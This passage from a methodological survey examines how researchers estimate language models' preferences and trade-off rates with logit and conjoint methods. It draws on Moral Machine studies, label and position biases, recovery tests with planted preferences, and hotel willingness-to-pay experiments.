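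The scale depends on which questions are asked as well as on the model. Buchanan and Foster selected their 680 pairs for statistical efficiency, which favours large differences between portfolios. When they drew pairs at random from the same grid, the scale rose from 1.48 to 2.03 for Gemma 4 and from 0.63 to 0.87 for Qwen 3 14B. β changed much less, from 0.0045 to 0.0047 for Gemma 4 and from 0.0033 to 0.0030 for Qwen 3 14B. A likely reason for the higher scale is that the score gap grows more slowly than the formula assumes once one portfolio is much better.

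### Where the randomness comes from

At temperature zero, a model gives the same answer to a repeated prompt almost every time, so the random term has to represent whatever the formula leaves out about a dilemma, such as the name of the street or the phrasing of a sentence. Buchanan and Foster likewise treat the scatter in their token-score regressions as error in the formula rather than sampling noise.

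If a researcher poses each of 20 dilemmas 100 times at temperature zero, the result is 2,000 answers but only 20 independent observations. Standard errors calculated as if all 2,000 answers were independent will be ten times too small.

Even at a positive temperature, a model may give the same answer every time it sees a prompt. Foster had six models play a game in which two players each secretly pick one of two actions. One player wins more when the actions match, and the other when they differ. He wrote twelve versions of each prompt, varying the actions' letters and order. Gemma 4, reasoning at a temperature of 1, answered each version 40 times. In the variants with lopsided prizes, it gave the same answer all 40 times for 65 of 72 versions of the matching player's prompt. With symmetric prizes, it picked whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 replies. Since each action was listed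 first in half of the prompts, its pooled share was 50 per cent, the same as if the model had chosen at random.

The newer closed models in the study, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, behaved much the same way. Even when Foster told them to choose a letter with a stated probability, such as one third, Haiku and Gemini always gave the more likely letter, and Luna gave the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. An external random number generator largely fixed this, so the models had trouble producing randomness rather than understanding the instruction.

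Foster therefore clusters his standard errors by prompt version, which allows errors to be correlated among replies to the same version. The usual formula is unreliable with only twelve clusters, so he computes significance by repeated resampling. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter method. It asked five models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names or invented cities, in two orders and 50 wordings, and counted the 100 resulting answers about a pair as one observation. The right unit of observation depends on the conclusion. For a claim about dilemmas in general, each dilemma should count as one observation, however often the model answers it.

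Blumer and colleagues also split the variation in their results by source. Depending on the model and the kind of item, wording accounted for about 1 to 20 per cent, the pair for 3 to 43 per cent, and "noise" for most of the rest. But they asked each pair only once in each order and wording, so the noise includes stable reactions to particular combinations of pair and wording. Only repeating identical prompts could separate these reactions from random variation.

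When a model reasons before answering, the randomness moves to the reasoning. Once the model has written that the bold portfolio is better, it is nearly certain to choose the matching letter, however close the decision was. The token scores for that letter mostly reflect the conclusion already written, so a researcher has to sample many separate chains of reasoning to learn how often the model would reach it. In Buchanan and Foster's small test, reasoning raised the scale of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.039 to 0.182 and lowered its β from 0.009 to 0.005, though Gemma 2's scale hardly changed.

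### One chooser or many?

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* fits one plain logit to each language model. Its justification is that the model and its settings stay the same throughout, so there are no differences between individuals. This is correct for immediate answers to a single prompt, because the prompt determines one set of scores, but the same model may apply different preference weights across prompts.

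A single language model can choose by many different sets of weights, depending on the prompt. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two models from 2024, to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo or Thor buying a refrigerator. Each character had randomly drawn weights on five attributes, and naming the character in a new prompt was enough for the model to choose largely by that character's weights.

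When differences follow a visible feature of the prompt, such as the character or story, a researcher can estimate separate weights for each character or story. Hidden differences are harder to handle, such as when a model's reasoning settles on a duty of honesty in some runs and on counting lives in others. With people, researchers find hidden types by asking each person several questions, since someone who puts honesty first in one dilemma tends to do so in the next. Separate runs of a language model are not linked in this way.

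Putting several dilemmas into one conversation would link the answers, but earlier answers would then influence later ones. Foster asked models to choose between two letters ten times in a row, with equal probability each time, while showing them their previous choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent draws would split evenly in only about a quarter of sequences. Without linked answers, the evidence for hidden types has to come from how the share of each answer changes with the stakes, as with the rule-switching model in the previous section, whose share of honest answers stayed flat.

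If a researcher ignores hidden types, the pooled scores may not describe any one type. In *AllotNet*, a choice model for humanitarian aid decisions, Nowak (2026) cites a 2023 result about comparisons that depend on a context the analyst doesn't see. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the comparisons ranks options as a Borda count does, by their average success against the others. An option that every type ranks second can then come first.

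### Choosers who never waver

In the previous section, the model that never lies had no finite weight on honesty. A similar problem arises when a model does trade honesty for lives but its answers never vary. Suppose it is honest whenever the lie saves up to three extra people and lies whenever it saves four or more. The weights *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5 fit this pattern and give the observed answer a probability of 62 per cent in the closest cases, where the lie saves three or four extra people. Multiplying both weights by ten raises that to 99.3 per cent, and larger multiples raise it further, so the likelihood has no maximum. Statisticians call this perfect separation. Software may report whatever large weights it had reached when it stopped.

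The trade-off rate is better identified. The answers show that it lies between three and four people per lie, but not where in that range, because a dilemma can only involve a whole number of people.

A model like this is easy to predict even though its weights have no finite estimate. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) simulated choosers ranging from random to nearly deterministic, and prediction improved under most of the rules tested as choices became more deterministic. High predictive accuracy is therefore not evidence that the weights are well estimated.

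Reading token scores avoids separation in open-weight models, since the scores stay finite even when the answer never changes. For closed models, researchers can penalize large weights, as described in the previous section. Plunkett and colleagues, who sampled at temperature zero, did this by giving each weight a normal prior with mean zero and variance one. Researchers can also ask more questions near the point of indifference, where the answers may start to vary. Buchanan and Foster recommend a second round of such questions when estimating a single model, but they used the same menus for all twelve of their models so that they could compare the models.

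A model can also respond too weakly to an attribute for the trade-off rate to be estimated precisely. Suppose the estimate of *b* is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05, and *c* is known to be 1.2. The estimated trade-off rate, *c*/*b*, is 12 people per lie. The 95% confidence interval for *b* runs from 0.002 to 0.198, which puts the rate between 6 and 600. The delta method, the usual shortcut for the standard error of a ratio, treats the rate as a linear function of *b* and gives an interval from 0.2 to 23.8. Buchanan and Foster, who use the delta method, warn that it is unsuitable when the denominator is close to zero.

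Their own results show that a ratio can be unstable even when its standard error is small. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest scale, had a β of 0.0091 with a standard error of 0.0004. When they presented the same kind of choice in a compact format, β fell to 0.0002. The slope on R fell by only about 0.0004, but that was nearly the whole slope. Gemma 4's slope fell by four times as much, but this was only about a fifth of its size, and κ also fell by about a fifth, so β stayed at 0.0044. Ministral 3, the most risk-averse model in the table, dropped from 0.011 to 0.004 in both alternative wordings. The two highest estimates of risk aversion thus come from the two models with the lowest scales, and both are unstable. The standard errors don't reflect this instability because they measure scatter across menus within one wording.

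### Tests against a known answer

Nobody knows the true trade-off rates of an ordinary language model, so researchers test their methods on choosers whose preferences they have set. Buchanan and Foster did this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, which means training it further. For each training pair, they computed the gap between the scores of "A" and "B" implied by a chosen β, and trained the model to reproduce it. They also penalised it for favouring a label, putting probability on other tokens, and changing the odds when a worse third portfolio appeared.

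On new pairs, the model trained towards β = 0.0001 gave an estimate of 0.000087, and the one trained towards 0.0045 gave 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but the targets are about 4 and 3.5 of their published standard errors away from the estimates. The misses are small in practice, at 13 and 1 per cent. The method also recovered scale, with estimates of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991 for three versions trained to scales of 1, 2 and 4.

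These results show that the estimator works when token scores follow the assumed formula. They don't show that the scores of a model without this training follow it, because the training pushed the scores towards the same equation that the regression fitted. The test pairs also had the same format as the training pairs, so a model with a planted β of 0.0045 might behave differently when it writes investment advice or manages an account.

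Plunkett and colleagues planted preferences less directly, by training on 50 example choices for each character. They then estimated the weights from new choices with a logistic regression, and these estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The mismatch could arise because the model learned the weights imperfectly or because the regression measured them imperfectly, and the correlation alone is not enough to determine which. The team treats the regression's weights as the ones the model uses, and there is some independent support for this. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, and these reports correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the same models without the training correlated at 0.10 and −0.01.

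Simulated choosers remove this ambiguity because their code follows the weights they are given exactly. *From Weights to Words* (2026) simulates participants with known weights who make noisy logit choices, then fits a logit of the same form to those choices. Such a test can reveal a faulty program or too few questions, but not whether real choosers follow another rule. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) goes further by correctly identifying which of several utility functions produced the choices of 73 simulated agents.

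The result of a recovery test may also depend on how noisy the simulated choosers are. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) tried to recover how quickly simulated agents learn from experience. As the agents' decisions became noisier, the estimates of learning speed became biased, and for fast learners they depended more on the noise than on the true speed. The estimates of the noise remained accurate. A recovery test for a language model therefore needs simulated choosers that are about as noisy as the model.

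Hidden types are difficult to recover even with very large samples. Nowak notes that for real preferences "there is no answer key", so he generated 104 million responses from an artificial population with planted moral types. His model recovered the overall ranking of seven ethical criteria perfectly, but its grouping of respondents by hidden type scored 0.671 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real answers.

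Blumer and colleagues simulated preferences unrelated to the features they were studying. They generated 25,000 random rankings of their items, used each ranking to decide every comparison, and recorded how often each feature appeared to win. In one random ranking, larger numbers won only 41 per cent of the time by chance. The five real models chose the larger number in 70 to 79 per cent of comparisons, well outside the usual range for random rankings.

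They also checked logit coefficients on language models without planted preferences. They built pairs of items that differed in one feature and were otherwise as similar as possible, then compared the models' choices with predictions from the logit fitted to the original pairs. The correlation was 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, with average errors of about five and eight percentage points. The check also showed that simple win rates can be misleading. Multiples of ten won between 37 and 52 per cent of their original comparisons, depending on the model, which looks like indifference or dislike, but they won more than 80 per cent of the matched pairs.

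## What can conjoint analysis show without assuming a utility function?

A logit needs a formula for utility, and the wrong formula can produce a trade-off rate for a language model that never weighs one value against another. Political scientists who use conjoint analysis often assume no such formula. They estimate how much more often a chooser picks an option when one of its attributes changes, averaged over everything else that varies. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced this measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). The AMCE is valid whether the chooser maximises utility, ranks the attributes strictly or settles for the first acceptable option.

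### How randomisation identifies the effect

Suppose a researcher rebuilds the flood dilemma by drawing each option's attributes at random. Each option has an even chance of being honest or a lie, and an even chance of saving one person or three, so some questions offer two honest options. Let Y(honest, *z*) be the probability that the language model picks an option if it is honest, where *z* stands for everything else in the question, including the rival option. The AMCE of honesty is

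AMCE = E[ Y(honest, Z) − Y(lie, Z) ],

where the average covers every combination Z that the design can produce, weighted by how often it produces it.

A person usually sees only one version of a question, so a survey doesn't reveal both terms. Randomisation gets around this. Because the draw for honesty is independent of all the other draws, honest options and lies come with the same mix of stakes and rivals, apart from chance. The AMCE therefore equals the difference between two observed shares:

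AMCE = P(picked | honest) − P(picked | lie).

Researchers usually compute the average marginal component effect (AMCE) with a linear regression of choices on attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) restates the proof that the regression coefficient equals the AMCE even when attributes interact, for example if honesty matters only when few lives are at stake.

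The proof assumes that earlier questions don't affect later answers. A researcher can guarantee this for a language model by starting a new conversation for each question. The proof also assumes that the order of the options makes no difference, which is often false for language models. Randomising the order independently of the attributes limits the resulting error, since a model that always picks the first option then has an AMCE of zero on every attribute.

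Language models also make it easy to keep collecting answers until a result looks significant. Molitor and colleagues simulated respondents who chose at random and tested one AMCE after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th. With ordinary significance tests, about 35 per cent of the simulated studies showed a false effect at some point, instead of the intended 5 per cent. With their corrected test, fewer than 5 per cent did.

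### Why an AMCE is not a weight

The language model from the earlier examples has *b* = 0.4 per person saved and *c* = 1.2 for honesty. Its trade-off rate is therefore three people per lie, whatever dilemmas it faces, but its AMCEs depend on the numbers in the design.

| People each option may save | AMCE of honesty | AMCE of saving more people | Honesty's AMCE divided by the AMCE per extra person |
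|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 3.1 |
| 1 or 21 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 5.4 |

When more lives are at stake, the number saved determines most choices, so honesty has less effect. The ratio in the last column is not a reliable estimate of the trade-off rate. It happens to be nearly right in the first row, but it is almost twice the true value in the second. The AMCE of saving more people does not rise above 0.50 because both options save the same number in half of the questions.

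An AMCE is more useful for a chooser without weights. The rule-switching model from earlier refuses to lie in 40 per cent of its runs and saves the most people in the rest, so it has no trade-off rate. In the design with one or three people, its AMCE for honesty is 0.35, and this correctly measures how much more often it picks honest options.

The marginal mean is the share of options with a given attribute level that the chooser picks, averaged over everything else. In the first row of the table, the marginal means are 63 per cent for honest options and 37 per cent for lies, and the AMCE is the difference between them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used marginal means to report how 14,239 people in seven countries chose between proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that put safety first were chosen 12 percentage points more often than those that put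 innovation first, which corresponds to marginal means of about 56 and 44 per cent if both kinds appeared equally often.

Since forced choices show only which proposal people like better, Lundgren and Tallberg also asked for ratings. Even the less popular features scored above the midpoint of the scale.

### The Moral Machine, for people and for language models

The best-known AMCEs come from the Moral Machine, the self-driving car website. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) reports that it had some 2.3 million participants. Six of its nine attributes describe the potential victims: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car swerves, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

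In 2024 Kazuhiro Takemoto published a text version of the Moral Machine for language models. Each scenario compares two groups on one of the six victim attributes and may also vary the three attributes that don't describe the victims. A scenario about age always sets younger people against older ones, so an AMCE of 0.6 in favour of the young means the model spares the young about 80 per cent of the time and the old about 20 per cent. AMCEs can reach 1 in this design but could not exceed 0.5 in the flood design, so comparing them across studies with different designs can be misleading.

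*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) gave the scenarios to 52 models released up to late 2024, usually 10,000 or 50,000 per model. Some typical AMCEs follow.

| AMCE in favour of | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Fit over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
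| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 | −0.4 |

Many models showed the main human preferences for saving humans and larger groups, but more strongly than people did. Preferences on other attributes could reverse between versions of the same product. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers, with an AMCE of −0.7, and the next favoured pedestrians, with an AMCE of 0.7.

To summarise how far a model is from people, the study treats the nine AMCEs as coordinates and computes the Euclidean distance

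D = √[ Σ (AMCE of the model − AMCE of people)² ].

A GPT-4 version from January 2024 was closest to people, at a distance of 0.6. The GPT-4o models were mostly 0.9 to 1.0 away, and the smallest Gemma 2 model was 2.0 away. Larger open models tended to be closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Newer versions were not reliably closer. For example, Llama's eight-billion-parameter model was 0.8 away in version 3 and 1.6 away in version 3.1.

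Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Standard models answered 10,000 scenarios and reasoning models answered the first 5,000. Distance from human judgments was proportional to model size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21 per cent closer to people, and one a thousand times larger was roughly twice as close. Size explained half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale. For closed models, Takemoto had to use published guesses of their size.

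Reasoning before answering was also associated with smaller distances, mainly in small models. The fitted equation implies that a reasoning model with one billion parameters is about 30 per cent closer to people than a standard model of the same size. The advantage shrinks to 9 per cent at 100 billion parameters and disappears at 1,000 billion. Release date made no significant difference, but 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend would be hard to detect and the result can't be extended to models released since.

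### Label habits that look like values

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the program used to generate the scenarios for Takemoto's 2024 study did not distribute the attributes evenly between the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". For example, choosing Case 1 meant saving the larger group in 75 per cent of the scenarios about group size, and saving the pets in 75 per cent of the scenarios about species.

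This breaks the independence needed to identify an AMCE. A model that answered "Case 1" regardless of content would get an AMCE of 0.5 for saving more people and 0.5 for saving pets over humans, while one that always answered "Case 2" would appear to prefer smaller groups and humans by the same amounts. Oh and Demberg saw this effect when they relabelled the cases "(A)" and "(B)" for Llama 2 7B. The model had leaned towards Case 1 but now nearly always chose (B) when it gave a valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

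Both of the larger studies refer to the 2024 study for how they generated their scenarios, so the flaw may affect them too. The two smallest Gemma 2 models had AMCEs of −0.4 for saving more people and 0.6 for saving humans over pets, which is close to what a tendency to answer "Case 2" would produce. That seems a more likely explanation than a preference for saving fewer people. If such tendencies weaken as models get larger, that may explain part of the relation between size and distance, rather than more human-like values.

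Oh and Demberg used a balanced set of scenarios and found AMCEs near zero on many attributes for OLMo, a family of small open models that chose Case 2 at least 95 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed preferences on several attributes, though many of these preferences differed substantially from those in the 2024 study.

They then asked four open models the same questions in 16 formats, varying the labels, the order of the cases, the punctuation and minor wording. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 formats for 12.6 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 1.3 per cent for Llama 3 8B and practically zero for the other two. Some answers would have changed even without a new format, because the team sampled at a temperature of 0.6. But swapping the order of the cases changed 78 per cent of Mistral 7B's answers, far more than the 50 per cent expected from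 guessing, so that model was mostly following position or label.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The flips support the narrower claim that a model's answer to a single scenario is a poor guide to its preferences. An AMCE averages over thousands of scenarios, so it can still detect a preference that is often overridden by the model's tendency to pick certain labels. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent when choosing between more and fewer people or between humans and pets, and its average preferences in these choices also resembled people's.

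### What the average leaves out

An attribute can make an option more likely to be chosen in some dilemmas and less likely in others. Suppose it raises the probability by 0.2 in 60 per cent of dilemmas and lowers it by 0.5 in the other 40 per cent. Its AMCE is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.08. The AMCE is negative even though the attribute helps in most dilemmas, because the average depends on the size of the effects as well as their direction.

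Political scientists disagree about how much this matters. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik point out that a positive AMCE for female candidates does not mean that most voters prefer women, since a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones. They prove that when attributes are independent and all levels are equally common, the AMCE is proportional to a difference in Borda scores, which count how many rivals each option beats. They conclude that the AMCE answers few of the questions political scientists care about.

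Bansak and colleagues, who include the three inventors of the AMCE, accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. They point out that every average effect combines direction and strength. They argue that this is an advantage in an election, because it makes the AMCE equal to the attribute's average effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote. Counting the voters who prefer an attribute can also be misleading. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but handedness would almost never decide their vote, so its AMCE would be close to zero. They add that ordinary conjoint data cannot reliably show what fraction of voters prefer an attribute, because each person answers too few questions.

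For a language model, the right measure depends on the claim. The AMCE for a known mix of requests is the right measure for forecasting how often a model will pick honest options over that mix, as Bansak and colleagues would advise. But saying that a model favours honesty suggests that honesty usually makes it more likely to choose an option, which a positive AMCE doesn't establish. This is much easier to test with a model than with voters, because a researcher can pose each dilemma twice, changing only whether the option is honest, repeat both versions many times, and count the dilemmas in which honesty helps.

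### How close is a model to the average person?

The distances in the Moral Machine studies are hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that flipped a coin in every scenario would have nine AMCEs of zero. Its distance from people, calculated from Ahmad and Takemoto's rounded figures for people, would be between 1.1 and 1.2. The median open model in their study, at 1.2, was no closer to people than the coin-flipping model would be, and most of the GPT-4o models, at 0.9 to 1.0, were only slightly closer.

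A person who always sided with the majority on the six victim attributes would save the humans, the larger group, the young, the women, the fit and those of high status. If this person ignored the other three attributes, their distance from the average person would be about 1.6, which is greater than the coin's. The human AMCE of 0.6 for species combines millions of people, some of whom may always save the humans while others vary their choice or save the pets. A language model can match it only by saving the pets in a fifth of the scenarios. A small distance therefore shows that a model chooses in roughly the same proportions as people do overall, but the model need not resemble any individual person.

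This also bears on an experiment that made models more human by adding noise. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, measured how undecided 32 open models were by the entropy of each choice,

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability of answering "Case 1". Entropy is 1 when the choice is even, 0.47 at 90 to 10 and 0 when the model is certain. Confidence differed more between models than between moral attributes. Gemma models were mostly confident and Llama models less so, whatever the scenario was about. People, by contrast, have a strong preference for saving more lives and a weak one about whether the car should swerve.

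The team then randomly switched off 10 per cent of the attention weights, the numbers that control which earlier words a model draws on, each time a model answered. This reduced the distance from people for 24 of the 32 models. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.70 to 0.55, and Qwen3 1.7B from 1.81 to 1.30. Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower overconfidence, but the average entropy of individual choices hardly changed. The entropy of the average choice rose, and that depends only on how evenly a model divides its answers between the two cases. Noise that weakened a model's habit of favouring one label would also raise this entropy, and it would reduce the distance without changing what the model values.

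An average of human preferences also combines countries whose preferences differ. Ng and Kasneci tested whether models reproduce these national differences, using dilemmas about whom a robot should help first. They put 57,600 questions to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. In the Moral Machine data, people in both the United States and Japan prefer on average to save the larger group, but the preference is much stronger in the United States. The models often chose the larger group so consistently that such differences disappeared. They matched national preferences nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese, and asking them to reason first sometimes made the match worse.

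Models can also agree with people on verdicts while weighing the factors behind them differently. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 206 stories from psychology papers, asked 25 people for a yes-or-no judgement on each, and computed AMCEs for factors such as whether a death was a means or a side effect. Larger and newer models, up to GPT-4, generally agreed with people more often, but they weighted the factors quite differently from people. These AMCEs are less trustworthy than those from a randomised design, because the factors came with the published stories and may be correlated.

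Even a perfect match on all nine Moral Machine AMCEs would not show how a model trades off one victim attribute against another. For example, no scenario makes the model choose between saving younger people and saving more people, so the answers cannot show how many older people it would let die to save one child. Estimating that trade-off requires dilemmas in which age and number conflict, and a choice model to convert the answers into a rate.

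## What trade-off rates have attribute experiments found?

Most experiments that set several attributes against each other are about shopping and money, because a price gives every trade-off a common unit and economists have already estimated what people pay for many of the same goods. We can learn little about morals from these experiments, but they are a good test of whether the method produces sensible numbers.

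### Hotel rooms in Hong Kong

For *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues took seven room attributes from a 2015 study of what people would pay for rooms at a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms differ in view, floor, access to the hotel club, contents of the free minibar, use of a smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which runs from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night (about US$210 to US$420). The attribute values combine into 480 rooms, which the team paired at random into 240 choices. In the prompt, they told the model that the user relies on it for all decisions and required it to answer A or B.

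The team fitted a separate logit to each model's answers and measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the attributes don't help to predict the choices and 1 when they predict them perfectly. The pseudo-R² was 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.80 for GPT-4o, both from 2024, and 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026.

Willingness to pay is the weight on a feature divided by the weight on price. For Llama, club access added 3.88 to a room's utility and each Hong Kong dollar of price subtracted 0.00207, so club access was worth about HK$1,874. The team then swapped the order of the two rooms in every question and refitted the logits. The table gives both values in Hong Kong dollars, with the original order first.

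| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
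| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

All three models valued club access and free cancellation far more than people did, and valued the view less. Indifference to price cannot explain this pattern, since it would raise every value by the same factor. Compared with people, Gemini valued cancellation 3.6 times as much and the view a third as much, so it also weighs the features differently. The human figures are from 2015, but adjusting them for inflation adds only about 18 per cent.

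The logit includes a constant for the second option, which captures any fixed preference for one position. We divided the published constants by the price weights to express this preference in money. Llama's choices imply a premium of about HK$960 for the room shown first, or HK$660 in the run with the order swapped. Gemini's premium was between HK$100 and HK$150, while GPT-4o slightly favoured the second room. Llama's premium for the first room was larger than its premium for a harbour view, which fell by more than half when the order changed.

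### When no sensible price comes out

Reusens and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of Claude Haiku, but left them out of the main results. Logits fitted these models' choices poorly, the models tended to pick the first room whatever it offered, and some had a positive weight on price, meaning that a higher price made a room more likely to be chosen. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room. A logit can still produce estimates for a language model that partly follows position, so it helps to compare the logit's predictions with predictions from presentation order alone. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) makes this comparison for a model's choices between ways of running a hospital emergency department.

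For larger models, the estimates became unreliable when the prompt described the user. Told that the user was a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheapest room every time. Price alone predicted its choices perfectly, so the logit's weights had no finite estimates. Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheapest room more than 95 per cent of the time. Their logits could still be fitted, but Llama's estimated value for club access was minus HK$190, which implausibly implies that it would have a budget traveller pay to avoid the club. When so few choices depart from the price rule, a handful of odd answers can determine the weights on the other attributes.

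Prompts describing a business traveller whose company pays for everything and wants them to be comfortable had the opposite effect. The value of club access rose to HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini, which is 109 times Gemini's original value. But no two rooms in the experiment differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so HK$92,562 is an extrapolation. It is so high mostly because Gemini gave price almost no weight, which is reasonable when somebody else is paying. Gemini's valuations of the amenities changed much less relative to one another. Its value for club access went from 3.2 times its value for the view to 5.4 times.

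Examples of the user's past choices had similar effects. After three examples in which the user chose the more expensive room, the value of club access rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. Three examples of choosing the cheaper room lowered it for all three models, but a single clear example of this raised most of GPT-4o's values. When the team combined the business traveller with three examples of choosing the more expensive room, Gemini's price weight turned positive, and dividing by it made every amenity's value negative. For Llama, combining the student with three examples of choosing the cheaper room gave more plausible values than the student alone, including HK$181 for club access.

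Not all of these shifts are errors, because an assistant should respond to what it knows about the user. But each estimate in Hong Kong dollars applies only to a model with a particular prompt. The same model can yield a reasonable price for club access, an absurdly high one, or none at all, depending on a sentence about who is travelling.

### An early case, from 2023

One of the first experiments of this kind found choices based on a single attribute. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens (a made-up currency) in one month and a larger amount up to three years after that. The larger amount grew with the delay at an annual interest rate between 5 and 200 per cent. They asked in 22 languages and listed each option first in half of the prompts.

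GPT-3.5 chose the later reward in 22 per cent of cases, a share that barely changed as the interest rate rose from 5 to 200 per cent. But when both rewards arrived at the same time, its choices responded to the amounts. Goli and Singh conclude that its preferences were lexicographic, with time ranked before money. A strictly lexicographic chooser would never take the later reward, so the answers fit a looser description in which the amounts didn't matter when the dates differed. Under either description, there is no rate at which more money makes up for delay.

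GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, so the team could estimate a discount rate δ. They assumed that a reward *r* arriving after *d* months has a present value of

PV = *r* / (1 + δ)^(*d*/12)

and that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to PV^(1/μ), where μ measures noise. Since PV^(1/μ) equals exp(log(PV)/μ), this is a logit whose systematic utility is the logarithm of present value, and μ sets the scale. The discount rate came to roughly 170 to 220 per cent a year, which means that GPT-4 wanted about three tokens in a year's time for each token now. In comparable experiments with people, the rates were all below 100 per cent.

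Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before choosing lowered its discount rate to about 120 to 150 per cent and raised the share of choices for the later reward from 16 to 34.5 per cent. It also changed the languages in which GPT-4 looked most patient. These results are for models from 2023, but they were an early sign that the way a model is prompted could matter as much as the choice of model.

### Which changes moved the hotel prices

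In the Hong Kong study, the wording changes with the largest effects were those to the descriptions of individual features. The original prompt explained that the club offers breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Without this explanation, Llama's value for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864, and the average over both orders fell by almost half for all three models. When the prompt added that famous people keep beautiful boats in the harbour and that guests can watch the sunset over the water, the value of the harbour view nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for Llama and GPT-4o.

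Reusens and colleagues see this as a weakness that hotels could exploit by writing long room descriptions. The concern is fair, but the experiment doesn't separate length from content. A club that serves breakfast is worth more than one the guest knows nothing about, and a person might also pay extra for a sunset. Adding an equally long sentence with no useful information would show how much of the change is due to length alone.

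Three paraphrases of the room descriptions were a cleaner test because they kept the content the same. Gemini's values stayed close together, GPT-4o's spread further, and some of Llama's values for the view, club access and smartphone became negative. Randomly re-pairing the same 480 rooms gave a similar pattern. Gemini's values changed little except for the floor, GPT-4o's value for the floor fell close to zero in one run, and Llama's values for the view and floor moved outside the range found with the paraphrases. Each fit used only 240 answers, so some of this movement is sampling error.

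Most values stayed about the same when prices were quoted in US dollars, although GPT-4o's value for club access rose above Llama's and one Llama run implied a preference for lower floors. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 also made little difference on average. In ten runs for each order, Gemini's estimates varied least and Llama's most, and the values at temperature zero were generally typical of the rest. Gemini had the better fit and also the more stable values in nearly every test.

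### A wider test with 28 models

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) is a larger experiment on hotel booking with newer models. It gave 28 models 3,600 choices among 179 real New York hotels. Half of the choices had two options and half had three, and each was shown in two orders. In one task, the model could book a three-star hotel with a review score of 8.0 for $148 or a four-star hotel with a score of 8.2 for $281. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model in the spring of 2026, chose the cheaper room, while Phi-4 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, chose the more expensive one.

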